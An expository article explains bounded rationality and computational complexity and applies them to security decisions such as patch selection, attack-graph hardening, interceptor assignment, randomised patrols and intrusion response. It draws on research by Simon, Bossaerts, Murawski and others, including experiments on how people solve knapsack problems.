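# Human cognitive limits, computational complexity and the division of security work between people and AI

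## What bounded rationality and computational complexity mean for a security decision

Bounded rationality is rational choice by someone with limited information, time and ability to compute. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s, in opposition to the view that decision-makers survey every option and pick the best. Computational complexity theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science that took shape around 1970, studies how much work it takes to solve a problem, whoever or whatever solves it. Together they explain how a competent person can fail to find the best answer even when they have every relevant fact.

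People who make security decisions increasingly work with decision-support systems, which are software that filters, ranks, explains or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. How to divide the work depends on what makes a decision difficult, and there can be more than one reason.

### Four settings

This section uses four people as examples. The first is an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Software raises alerts all day, and the analyst decides which to investigate, which to close, and when to cut a machine off from the network. The second is an air battle manager, a military officer who directs fighters, tankers and other aircraft from a radar plane or a ground station. When an unknown aircraft appears, the officer may have to redo the plan within minutes.

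A baggage screener has even less time. They look at an X-ray image for a few seconds and either clear the bag or send it for a search, knowing that nearly every bag is harmless. An intelligence analyst may have weeks to write an assessment of what a foreign government is probably about to do, but works from reports of uneven reliability, some of which an adversary may have planted.

All four are operators: people who must make or approve a security decision.

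### What Simon denied

Economists of Simon's day modelled the rational person as an optimiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* summarises the standard version, in which a person maximises expected utility. They put a value on every possible consequence of each option, weight each value by its probability, add up the weighted values for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

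In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out what fully rational choice demands. The chooser must be able to specify every possible outcome exactly, so that nothing unforeseen can happen, and rank all the outcomes consistently, however different they are. The chooser must also know what each option leads to, or at least how likely each result is. An air battle manager who worked this way would need every possible allocation of aircraft, every enemy response to each one, the odds of each response, and a single scale on which to compare losing a tanker with letting a bomber through. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform such computations in choices of any complexity, though he conceded that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind.

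Simon suggested that people simplify the question instead. Suppose someone selling a house has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one comes. The seller sets an acceptable price ($15,000 in Simon's example) and sorts offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this threshold an aspiration level. It rises after a run of good offers and falls when good offers are scarce, so the search tends to end.

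Simon derived the optimal way to set the price. Each day, the seller should hold out for the amount they could expect to get by refusing every offer that day and choosing optimally from the next day on. To compute that amount, the seller needs the probabilities of the offers on every future day. A seller who doesn't know those probabilities starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts.

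Simon used chess to get a rough measure of the savings. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. A player who looks for a clearly won position, and checks only whether the opponent can prevent it, needs to examine far fewer. Simon tried this on two positions and examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Two positions are not much evidence, and Simon noted that the method works only if enough of the winning positions can be recognised as winning.

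Satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Simon's 1955 paper describes the idea, but he introduced the word in a companion paper of 1956, which focused on the environment instead of the chooser. He later summed up the 1956 paper in a passage of his autobiography that Collins (2012) reproduces in *Simon’s Models of My Life*. He wrote that simple choice mechanisms can keep an organism alive in an uncertain environment, even when it has several needs that can't be compared on a common scale. On this view, natural selection also satisfices, because survivors only have to be fitter than the competitors that lost.

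None of this makes people irrational, unless the word covers any departure from maximising utility. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) pointed out that the economist Gary Becker defined it that way. Simon claimed that someone can have good reasons for a choice without having compared it with every alternative.

### Ten hours, three patches

An organisation must decide which of three patches (software updates that close security holes) to install during a 10-hour maintenance window, when technicians may take servers offline. Patch A takes 6 hours and removes 13 units of risk. Patches B and C each take 5 hours and remove 10 units.

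An obvious rule is to start with whatever removes the most risk per hour. A removes about 2.17 units per hour and B and C remove 2 each, so A goes first. That leaves 4 hours, which is too short for B or C, so the rule removes only 13 units that night. B and C together would have filled the window exactly and removed 20.

With three patches, nobody needs a rule, because there are only eight possible selections, counting the empty one. Three overrun the window (A with B, A with C, and all three), and B with C is the best of the five that fit. Each additional patch doubles the number of selections, because every earlier selection can now come with or without it. Six patches give 64 selections, and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checks a billion selections a second would need around 18 minutes for 40 patches, 36 years for 60 and 38 million years for 80. A computer a thousand times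 faster could handle about ten more patches in the same time.

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants the most valuable load under a weight limit. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an example with ten items and a weight limit of 265. Packing the items in order of their value-to-weight ratio, highest first, yields a load worth 322 and leaves 42 units of capacity unused. The best load is worth 375 and uses the full capacity, though one of its three items ranks only eighth out of ten by ratio.

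Simon's Nobel lecture describes two options for someone who cannot compute the best answer to a realistic problem. They can simplify the problem until they can compute the best answer, or keep it realistic and accept a good enough answer. A patch planner could take the first approach by assuming that patches never interfere with one another, or the second by keeping all the dependencies and accepting any plan that removes, say, 18 units. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

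### P, NP and NP-hard

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question, such as which patches fit in a maintenance window. An instance is that question with specific numbers filled in. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the instance, usually written *n*.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems for which some method always finishes within *k* × *n^c* steps, where *n* is the size of the instance and *k* and *c* are fixed numbers. If *c* is 2, doubling the size of the instance quadruples that limit, which is tolerable. If a method instead takes 2^*n* steps, adding a single item doubles the work.

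NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".) The patching question becomes a yes-or-no problem if we ask whether any selection fits in 10 hours and removes at least 20 units. The list "B and C" is evidence for a "yes", and checking it takes two additions, one for the hours and one for the units. Every problem in P is also in NP.

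A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. The yes-or-no version of the knapsack problem is NP-complete. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, because someone who knew that the best possible total was 20 could immediately answer the yes-or-no question for any target.

Nobody knows a fast method that solves every instance of any NP-hard problem exactly, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, open since 1971. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt by a group of AI agents to answer it, which had not succeeded by late November 2026. The same week, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished AI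 results but still treated P versus NP as unsolved.

Whether P equals NP may matter less than it sounds to someone planning patches. A proof that they are equal could come with a method too slow to use. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing already deliver most of the good consequences of P = NP, while cryptography remains unbroken.

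A problem with a vast number of options can still be easy. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to order 20 alerts, but sorting them by severity takes fewer than 100 comparisons. An NP-hard problem can also have easy instances, such as the patching example. Its durations are whole hours and its window is short, so a computer can fill in a table that records, for each patch in turn and each number of hours from 0 to 10, the most risk that the patches considered so far could remove in that time. For 40 patches, the table has 440 entries, compared with a trillion subsets in the full list. The table becomes much larger when the durations have many digits, and the method must be changed when patches interact, for instance when one requires another or two together break a server.

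Much therefore depends on which instances people face. Bossaerts and colleagues admit that little is known about this, though in the cases researchers have examined, many real-world instances were highly complex.

### Measuring a decision by the computation it requires

Simon connected bounded rationality to computational complexity in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). He took the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, and argued that there were too many tours for any computer, "present and prospective", to check. He concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems had to be a theory of good procedures, since nobody could compute the best answers. His judgement about computers now looks dated, because specialised software has found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities, although no known method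 does this quickly in every case.

Simon did not offer a unit of measurement. Peter Bossaerts and Carsten Murawski, decision researchers who were then both at the University of Melbourne, proposed one in a 2017 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They treated a decision as a computation and the decision-maker as a computing system with limited resources, meaning the number of operations and the amount of memory. They then asked what resources the decision requires and what capacity the decision-maker has. Murawski (2026) restates both questions in *Carsten Murawski's research overview*. When the requirement exceeds the capacity, one should not expect the best choice, however diligent the person is.

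This means that much of the difficulty lies in the task and can be measured before anyone makes a decision. Murawski acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that the number of operations depends on the method, and nobody knows which methods people really use. An early study assumed one common method for the knapsack problem. The group's later work looks for properties of the instance that predict difficulty whatever the method, and its experiments have found that people solve knapsack instances less often as the measured difficulty rises.

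Defenders of the view that people choose optimally have a standard reply, which is that people only choose *as if* they carried out the calculations, just as a billiards player need not know any physics. Bossaerts and colleagues think this reply fails for hard problems. If someone's choices match the best answers to a supposedly intractable problem, that person has somehow solved it, so it was not intractable. The argument seems right, but only experiments can settle whether people's choices do match the best answers on the instances they meet.

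### Lack of evidence and lack of computation

Suppose someone logs in to an executive's account at three in the morning from a country where the company has no office. It may be a thief, or the executive on holiday. If both explanations fit everything in the logs, more thought won't help the SOC analyst tell them apart, but a phone call might settle it in a minute. The patch list poses the opposite problem, because all the numbers are already available and the difficulty is in working out the answer from them.

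In his Nobel lecture, Simon gave two separate reasons why people know the consequences of their choices so imperfectly: limited computational power and uncertainty in the outside world. Murawski makes the distinction more exact. Limited evidence caps the accuracy that any method of inference could reach, and limited computation can keep a decision-maker below that cap. He calls this shortfall the information-computation gap.

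A pair of tasks from Bossaerts and colleagues shows how alike the two can look. In one, a player faces ten securities, each equally likely to pay $1 or nothing. In each of 30 rounds, the player gets a signal about each security that is right 70 per cent of the time. Waiting helps, because after 30 rounds the majority of signals about any one security is right about 98 per cent of the time.

The other task also has ten securities that pay $1 or nothing, but each corresponds to an item in the ten-item knapsack and pays only if that item belongs to the best load. The player could try random loads and come to favour the items that appear in the better ones. This is learning from samples, as before, but Bossaerts and colleagues argue that it is ineffective in such cases. The player has all the facts from the start. Whether an item belongs depends on what else is in the knapsack, and trying random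 loads is a poor way to work that out.

A shortage of evidence and a shortage of computation need different remedies. A baggage screener is usually short of evidence when a dense object hides whatever lies behind it, and needs another sensor, another source, or permission to open the bag. Someone short of computation needs more time, better software, a simpler version of the question, or a lower aspiration level. Applying the wrong remedy does harm. An air battle manager who enters an unidentified aircraft into a planning tool as "hostile" gets a precise plan based on an identification that may be wrong. A patch planner who subscribes to one more list of vulnerabilities has even more subsets to compare, which makes the choice harder.

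People making security decisions often lack both information and the capacity to work through what they have. An intelligence analyst with 20 reports, each of which may be true or false, has just over a million combinations to test for consistency, and may also lack the one source who knows which reports are true. A twenty-first report doubles the number of combinations, but it could still be worth having if it shows whether several of the others are true.

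## Why many security decisions are computationally hard

Choosing patches is NP-hard. To prove that a decision is NP-hard, researchers take a problem already known to be NP-hard and show how to rewrite every instance of it as an instance of the new problem. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the old one. Researchers have done this for decisions in network defence, air defence, patrolling and the interpretation of evidence. They have proved a stronger hardness result for responding to an intruder whom the defender can't fully observe.

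### Closing an intruder's routes

An attack graph maps every sequence of steps an intruder could take to reach a goal, such as full control of a database server. Each point is a state of the network, and each arrow is an exploit that takes the intruder from one state to the next. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), Jha, Sheyner and Wing complained that security teams still drew these graphs by hand on whiteboards. The researchers generated the graphs with a model checker, which is software that searches the states a system can reach.

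Their example has two servers behind a firewall and an intruder with four exploits. On one route, the intruder takes over the first server through a flaw in its remote-access service and plants a file on the second server that makes that server trust other machines. The intruder then logs in to the second server without a password and uses a flaw in a local program to take full control. When the researchers added two more servers, four more exploits and some new vulnerabilities, the graph grew to 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows.

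Given such a graph, the defender must find the smallest set of exploits to block so that no route to the goal remains. A computer can check whether a proposed set blocks every route by deleting the blocked arrows and looking for a remaining path, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. But finding the smallest set is NP-hard. Jha and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to the hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a collection. Here, each set contains the exploits that the intruder uses on one route.

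In the two-server network the choice of fix is obvious, because every route needs the same three exploits and blocking any one of them is enough. The choice is less obvious when fixes overlap. Suppose an intruder has six routes. Fix A closes routes 1, 2 and 3, fix B closes 4, 5 and 6, and fix C closes 1, 2, 4 and 5. A defender who starts with C because it closes the most routes still needs A to close route 3 and B to close route 6. That takes three fixes, although A and B alone would have closed all six routes.

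The problem is hard because the same exploit usually appears as many arrows in the graph, and blocking it removes them all at once. If each fix removed only one arrow, the defender would face the minimum cut problem, which computers solve quickly even on large graphs.

Starting with whatever closes the most routes is a heuristic, a simple rule that saves computation but does not guarantee the best answer. Jha and colleagues give a version with an approximation guarantee, a proof that a fast method always comes within a stated distance of the best answer. If no exploit belongs to more than *d* of the intruder's winning combinations, the rule blocks at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d* times as many exploits as necessary. That is about 2.1 times as many for *d* = 4, as in the six-route example, and about 5.2 times for *d* = 100.

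This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a small graph can contain a huge number of combinations. With 20 exploits, a single exploit can belong to more than 500,000 combinations. The guarantee then weakens to about 14 times the minimum, which is nearly useless when there are only 20 exploits to block. The rule may still do well in practice, but the proof gives little reason to expect that. A much better guarantee is unlikely, because Irit Dinur and David Steurer showed in 2014 that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a substantially smaller ratio for hitting set problems in general.

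Building the graph is also difficult. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* argues that a model checker may be unable to handle a realistic set of exploits, even on a modest-sized network.

### Interceptors and incoming threats

An air battle manager who faces a raid has to decide which interceptor goes to which threat. The inputs are a value *V_j* for each threat *j*, which reflects how much it matters to stop it, and a probability *p_ij* that interceptor *i* would destroy threat *j*. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard formula. The defender should

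minimise Σ *V_j* × Π (1 − *p_ij*)

where the product Π runs over the interceptors assigned to threat *j*, and the sum Σ runs over all the threats. The product is the chance that every interceptor sent against that threat misses. The sum is therefore the total value that the defender can expect to survive.

Suppose a defender has two interceptors and faces two threats, A worth 10 and B worth 6. Interceptor 1 has an 80 per cent chance of stopping A and a 70 per cent chance of stopping B. Interceptor 2 has a 70 per cent chance of stopping A but only a 10 per cent chance of stopping B.

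| Interceptor 1 | Interceptor 2 | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 + 6 = 6.6 |
| A | B | 2 + 5.4 = 7.4 |
| B | A | 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 |
| B | B | 10 + 1.62 = 11.62 |

The most effective single shot is interceptor 1 at A, which removes 8 units of expected value. Interceptor 2 is then also most effective against A, and the defender ends up with 6.6. The best plan instead fires interceptor 1 at B, because it is the only interceptor effective against B.

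Ten interceptors can be assigned to ten threats in 10^10 (ten billion) ways, and 20 to 20 in about 10^26. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the yes-or-no version of this problem is NP-complete. The large number of assignments is not enough to make it hard, as the example of sorting alerts showed. It is hard only when the interceptors differ and a threat may receive more than one. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) lists two special cases that people could already solve exactly. In one, all the interceptors are identical, and the defender gets an optimal result by assigning them one at a time, always to the threat where the next shot removes the most value. In the other, no threat may receive more than one interceptor.

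### Patrols that an attacker can watch

Los Angeles International Airport has six inbound roads and eight terminals. The airport's police had too few officers to run checkpoints on every road at all times, and too few dog teams to cover every terminal, according to Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. Anyone who watched a fixed rota for a few weeks would have seen where the gaps were. In August 2007 the airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomises the checkpoints and patrols. Staff can adjust or override its schedule when local circumstances require, according to Pita and Jain's *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009).

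ARMOR's designers modelled the situation as a Stackelberg security game. The defender moves first by committing to a probability for each way of placing the teams. The attacker then picks a target, knowing these probabilities but not which placement will be used that day.

Suppose one dog team has two terminals to guard. The defender loses 6 if terminal 1 is attacked while the team is elsewhere, 3 if terminal 2 is, and nothing if the team is at the terminal attacked. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If the team always guards terminal 1, the attacker goes to terminal 2 and gains 3. If the team guards terminal 1 on two-thirds of days, chosen at random, and terminal 2 on the rest, the attacker's expected gain is 2 at either terminal. No other probability makes the attacker's best expected gain lower.

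Ten interchangeable teams can be placed on 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, too many for anyone to work out a separate probability for each. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) showed in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* that this is unnecessary when each team guards one target. A computer can instead calculate the probability with which each team should guard each target, which takes at most 1,000 numbers. It repeats the calculation for each target the attacker might prefer and keeps the result that is best for the defender. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that some lottery over actual placements produces exactly those probabilities. A computer can also find that lottery quickly, so this version of the problem is computationally easy.

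The shortcut can fail when one team covers two targets, as air marshals do when they fly out and back. Suppose A and B are outbound flights and C and D are return flights. One team can fly A and C or B and D, and the other can fly A and D or B and C. If each team chooses by coin toss, it covers each flight half the time. The two teams' probabilities add up to one for every flight, but the teams always overlap on one flight, so they cover only three of the four. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard when teams differ in which pairs they can cover, even if the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss. If the teams are interchangeable, the problem is easy again for pairs but hard for trips of three or more flights.

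Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that the general form of the Los Angeles problem, with several possible types of attacker, is also NP-hard. The airport could still use an exact method because its instance was small enough for a computer to list every placement. The air marshals' schedule is too large for this.

### Attackers who do not pick the best target

All these calculations assume an attacker who always chooses the target with the highest expected gain. Real attackers have bounded rationality too. One common way to allow for this is the quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced into game theory in 1995. If *U_i* is the attacker's expected gain from target *i*, then

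probability of attacking target *i* = e^(λ*U_i*) / Σ e^(λ*U_j*)

where the sum runs over all the targets. The number λ measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in gain. If λ is 0, the attacker picks at random. With two targets worth 4 and 2, an attacker with a λ of 0.1 chooses the better one 55 per cent of the time, and an attacker with a λ of 1 chooses it 88 per cent of the time. As λ grows, the attacker approaches perfect rationality.

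This changes what the defender should do. In the two-terminal example, the best response to a random attacker is to guard terminal 1 every day, which cuts the average loss from 2 to 1.5. Against an attacker with a λ of 0.5, the defender should guard terminal 1 on about 74 per cent of days, for an average loss of about 1.94. These reductions are modest, and a wrong guess about λ can increase the loss by more than a correct guess would reduce it. For example, a defender who guards terminal 1 every day loses 3 against a calculating attacker.

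It also changes the computation, because each target's chance of attack now depends on the cover at every other target through a nonlinear function. The linear programs that solve the easy cases no longer apply, and a method that improves the schedule step by step can get stuck at one that is better than similar schedules but not the best overall.

Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, tested how people behave when a defender bluffs. Online workers played employees trying to steal data from six computers, while defenders monitored two at a time. Players could see each computer's reward, its penalty and how often it was monitored. After picking a computer, a player always saw a warning if it was being monitored, and sometimes saw the same warning if it was not. The player then chose to attack or withdraw. Each player completed 100 trials.

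The researchers set the rate of bluffing so that an attack after a warning earned zero points on average. A computer with a reward and a penalty of 5 points each, which the defenders watched 36 per cent of the time, gave a false warning on 56 per cent of unwatched occasions, so its warnings were as likely to be false as true. In theory, a perfectly rational attacker would withdraw at every warning and so attack on only 33 per cent of trials. The 98 people who played this version attacked on 79 per cent. Another group, who also saw how often each computer's warnings were false, attacked on 81 per cent. People attacked on 98 per cent of trials when there were no warnings, so the bluffing reduced attacks, but by much less than the theory predicted.

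The 33 per cent figure, however, assumes that attackers withdraw when attacking and withdrawing have the same expected value. If attacking after a warning is worth nothing on average, a player who ignores every warning does no worse than one who obeys them all. Total points did not differ between the groups, so the players did not lose points by persisting. Their persistence was mainly a problem for the defender, whose scheme needed them to withdraw.

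Quantal response doesn't explain the result either. Whatever λ is, the formula gives an even split between two options of equal value, but people attacked after nearly three-quarters of warnings. Cranford and colleagues reproduced this with a model of memory in which people recall their past expectations as well as what happened, so one bad outcome does little to discourage them. An earlier version that stored only outcomes predicted attacks after about half of warnings. A defender could break the tie by bluffing slightly less, but someone who relies on a few remembered wins might attack anyway. The participants were playing for a bonus of at most $4.50, and intruders who risk prison may behave differently.

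### The explanation that fits best

Analysts often have to infer the causes of what they observe. Suppose the alerts on a server could mean that someone has stolen a password, that an administrator has misconfigured the server, or both. Given the evidence, the chance is 40 per cent that only the theft happened, 35 per cent that only the misconfiguration did, and 25 per cent that both did. An analyst who considers each cause separately finds that theft (65 per cent) and misconfiguration (60 per cent) are both probable, and concludes that both happened, which is the least likely of the three explanations. To find the most likely one, the analyst has to compare whole combinations of causes, and the number of combinations grows as quickly as the number of possible selections of patches.

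A Bayesian network is a compact way to write down such a problem. It is a diagram in which each variable has an arrow from each of its direct causes and a table of its probabilities for every combination of those causes' states. Pytlak and colleagues mention that air-defence systems use these networks to judge whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. Given the network and the observations, the analyst wants either the probability of one hypothesis or the most probable explanation, which is the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables.

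Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing the probability of a single hypothesis in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. His proof starts from satisfiability, the question of whether any combination of true and false values meets every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Cooper showed how to turn any such list into a Bayesian network. Each letter becomes a coin toss, each condition becomes a variable that is true when the tosses meet it, and a final variable is true when every condition is met. The final variable has a probability above zero only if some combination meets the whole list. Anyone who could compute that probability quickly could therefore solve satisfiability quickly. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that finding the most probable explanation is also NP-hard.

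In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed margin of the true probability is NP-hard. But the difficulty depends on the shape of the network. If no two variables are connected by more than one path, and none has many direct causes, a computer can pass probabilities along the arrows and finish quickly. The calculation becomes hard when causes and effects form many interlocking loops, as they may when several reports draw on the same few sources.

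### An intruder whom the defender cannot see

The tasks so far involve a single decision on fixed information, but a defender responding to an intrusion has to decide repeatedly and learns about the intruder only indirectly. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) models a defender who protects a group of servers and sees the stream of alerts but not how many servers the intruder controls. At each step the defender either waits or restores the servers. Restoring them removes the intruder but interrupts service, while waiting does more harm the further the intruder has spread.

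The defender in this model keeps a belief, a probability for each possible number of compromised servers, and revises it after each observation. With a single server, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the chance of compromise is 5 per cent, and a burst of alerts occurs 60 per cent of the time on a compromised server and 10 per cent of the time on a clean one. One burst raises the chance to 24 per cent, and a second raises it to about 65 per cent if nothing has changed in between. Deciding whether to act at 24 per cent is harder because it depends on how fast the intruder spreads, what the defender may learn from the next alerts, and what the defender would do in response.

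If the attacker behaves in a fixed, known way, the defender's decision problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A full plan must specify an action for every possible history of observations. With two actions, ten decisions and only two kinds of observation, there are 1,023 such histories and 2^1023 possible plans.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. These problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and most researchers believe they are harder. A proposed list of patches is easy to check, but a response plan may be too long even to write down. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if the number of steps is unlimited and later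 outcomes count as much as early ones, no algorithm, however slow, can always decide whether a plan of a given quality exists.

Some kinds of intrusion response can still be manageable. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) treated some of them as a question of when to act. Under certain conditions on how alerts relate to intrusions, the best plan is to act once the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. The defender then has to find a few thresholds instead of an action for every possible history of alerts.

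All of this assumes that the model is right. When the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, researchers first took it for a version of Petya, a program that locks files for ransom. As Hammar and colleagues recount, many organisations responded as they would to ransomware, although NotPetya was designed to destroy data. A faster computer would not have helped them, because their model of the attack was wrong.

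### From the worst case to the usual case

If P does not equal NP, any fast method for an NP-hard problem must fail on some instances. This limit applies to people and machines alike, so an operator cannot remove it by handing the problem to an AI system. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, so proving that a problem is NP-hard does not show which instances are difficult, how common they are, or whether the operator's instance is one of them.

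The interceptor problem is NP-hard, yet much larger cases have become solvable over time. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved cases with up to 80 of each. In 2025, Bertsimas and Paskov reported in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* that they had solved cases with 10,000 of each on a laptop.

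Bertsimas and Paskov's program works with patterns, which are sets of interceptors that the defender could fire at one threat. There are too many patterns to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the best mix of them, temporarily allowing fractions of a pattern. It then calculates how much each interceptor is worth in that mix, and searches for new patterns that would achieve more than the interceptors they use are worth. When no such pattern remains, the value of the mix is a limit that no assignment of whole patterns can beat. The program then removes the fractions by trying alternatives, and uses such limits to discard most of the alternatives unexamined.

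The size of a problem is a poor guide to how long the method takes to solve it. When Pytlak and colleagues ran the method on a desktop computer, a case with 10,000 threats and 10,000 weapons took 184 seconds. A case with 5,000 of each took 22 seconds, but one with 5,000 threats and 7,500 weapons took 1,169 seconds. In that slow case the defender had weapons to spare, so a slightly worse plan would probably have done little harm.

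A small change to the problem can make it hard again. Air defenders often fire, see which threats remain, and fire again. To plan this perfectly, a computer would have to evaluate every combination of surviving threats, and 100 threats have about 10^30 combinations. Pytlak and colleagues found no published results for this approach at realistic sizes. Their own program plans all the remaining rounds as if every current threat would survive, carries out only the first round, then checks which threats remain and plans again. In simulations with 400 weapons and 400 threats, three rounds left surviving threats with a total value of about 1,300 units on average, compared with 2,458 for a single volley. With 20 weapons against 80 threats, looking between rounds made almost no difference. No new threats arrived during these simulations, and nobody knows how close the plans came to the best possible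 ones.

Approximation guarantees offer some protection, but how much depends on what they measure. For the knapsack problem, a fast method can come as close to the best value as the planner likes. For interceptors, a 1978 theorem by Marshall Fisher, George Nemhauser and Laurence Wolsey implies that taking the most effective shot each time removes at least half as much value as the best plan would. In the two-threat example, this method does much better than the guarantee, removing 9.4 units compared with 11.2 for the best plan. But if the best plan would stop nearly the whole raid, a plan that achieves only half as much would let about half of it through.

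Good average performance is also less reassuring in security than in warehouse planning, because an opponent helps choose the problems the defender faces. An attacker who knew that the defender always took the most effective shot first could send pairs of threats like A and B and count on the second getting through.

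## How people's decisions get worse as problems get harder

Since 2016, researchers at the University of Melbourne have tested whether people struggle on the same problem instances as computers, and how badly, which proofs of NP-hardness don't show. They have used puzzles small enough for a computer to work out both the right answer and the effort needed to reach it.

### Eight knapsacks

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 volunteers eight instances of the knapsack problem, each with 10 or 12 items. Participants clicked items in and out of the knapsack while the screen showed the total value and weight of their selection. They had two attempts of up to four minutes each at every instance, and earned more money the closer they came to the best possible value.

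People found the best load in 37.4 per cent of attempts. Trying loads at random would have worked about 10 per cent of the time, so they were searching in some systematic way. Success ranged from 74 per cent of attempts on the easiest instance to fewer than 3 per cent on the hardest.

Murawski and Bossaerts explained the differences with an algorithm that the computer scientist Sartaj Sahni published in 1975. It tries every possible starting group of *k* items, fills the rest of the knapsack in order of value-to-weight ratio, and keeps the best load it finds. The smallest *k* that produces the best possible load measures how much searching the instance requires. In the patching example, that *k* is 1. When *k* is 0, the algorithm picks patch A and reaches only 13 units of risk. When it starts with patch B, A no longer fits but C does, and it reaches the best possible total of 20.

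The eight knapsacks had *k* values from 0 to 4, and people solved them less often as *k* rose. An earlier experiment with 124 people and the same instances had found the same pattern. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the instances again with 40 people to study stimulant drugs. In that study, each increase of 1 in *k* cut the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 43 per cent, so the odds at *k* = 4 were roughly a tenth of those at *k* = 0. According to Murawski, the algorithm's workload also predicted how long people spent on each instance.

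The record of clicks shows that people tended to start with the items that had the best ratios and then look for swaps. When they removed a wrong item, it was usually one they had added recently. They rarely reconsidered their early choices, so a poor first load tended to lead to a poor final one. A patch planner who has picked A faces the same problem, because replacing A with B makes the plan worse until C is added too. On the instances with a high *k*, people who swapped several items at once did better.

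Of the people who found the best load on their first attempt at an instance, 31.2 per cent failed to find it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts concluded that most people did not know when they had succeeded. That is plausible, though some may have known and then forgotten the combination.

Participants also kept searching long after they had stopped finding improvements, then submitted before the time ran out. The researchers read this as evidence against both optimising and Simon's idea that people stop searching once they reach an aspiration level. But someone who can't tell whether a better load exists has a reason to keep looking for a while.

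People who missed the best load in this experiment usually lost little value. The average submission had 97.4 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 85.3 per cent for a random full knapsack. A load that came close in value could still contain mostly the wrong items. A planner who only wants low total risk can accept a near miss, but one who has to meet a fixed requirement can't. Murawski also reports that people's solutions fall further short of the best on problems that are harder to approximate in theory.

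### Hard for which algorithm?

Sahni's algorithm is only one way to fill a knapsack, and different instances are hard for other algorithms. Bowman and colleagues listed how much work a widely used general-purpose solver needed to do for each of the eight knapsacks. The solver took 25,961 deduction steps on an instance with a *k* of 2, but only 1,117 on one with a *k* of 3. Its workload had little simple relation to how well people did.

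The size of the table that a computer could fill in to solve the problem, as in the patching example, didn't predict how well people did either. Murawski and Bossaerts had expected this. They estimated that one instance needed about 109 bits of memory, many times what a person can hold in mind.

A researcher who relies on only one or two algorithms could pick whichever happened to match people's mistakes. The Melbourne group therefore turned to properties of the problem instance itself.

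The idea is clearest in satisfiability. Five variables, each true or false, have 32 possible combinations. A condition that names three of them, as in the earlier example, rules out one combination in eight. On average, 10 random conditions of this kind leave about 8.4 combinations, 24 leave 1.3, and 35 leave 0.3.

Almost any sensible attempt solves a problem with few conditions, while a problem with many conditions produces contradictions quickly, so the solver can give up. Between these extremes, the solver may have to work through most of the combinations to find the only one that works, or to be sure that none does.

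An instance's constrainedness is how tightly its requirements limit the possible solutions, measured by the number of conditions per variable. As constrainedness rises, random instances go from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. With very many variables, the change is abrupt and happens at about 4.27 conditions per variable. With five variables, it is more gradual, and half of random instances are solvable at 4.8.

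Algorithms take longest, on average, near this threshold. Typical-case complexity is the average difficulty of random instances with the same degree of constrainedness, so it is high near the threshold and low on either side. Anyone can estimate it without solving the instance.

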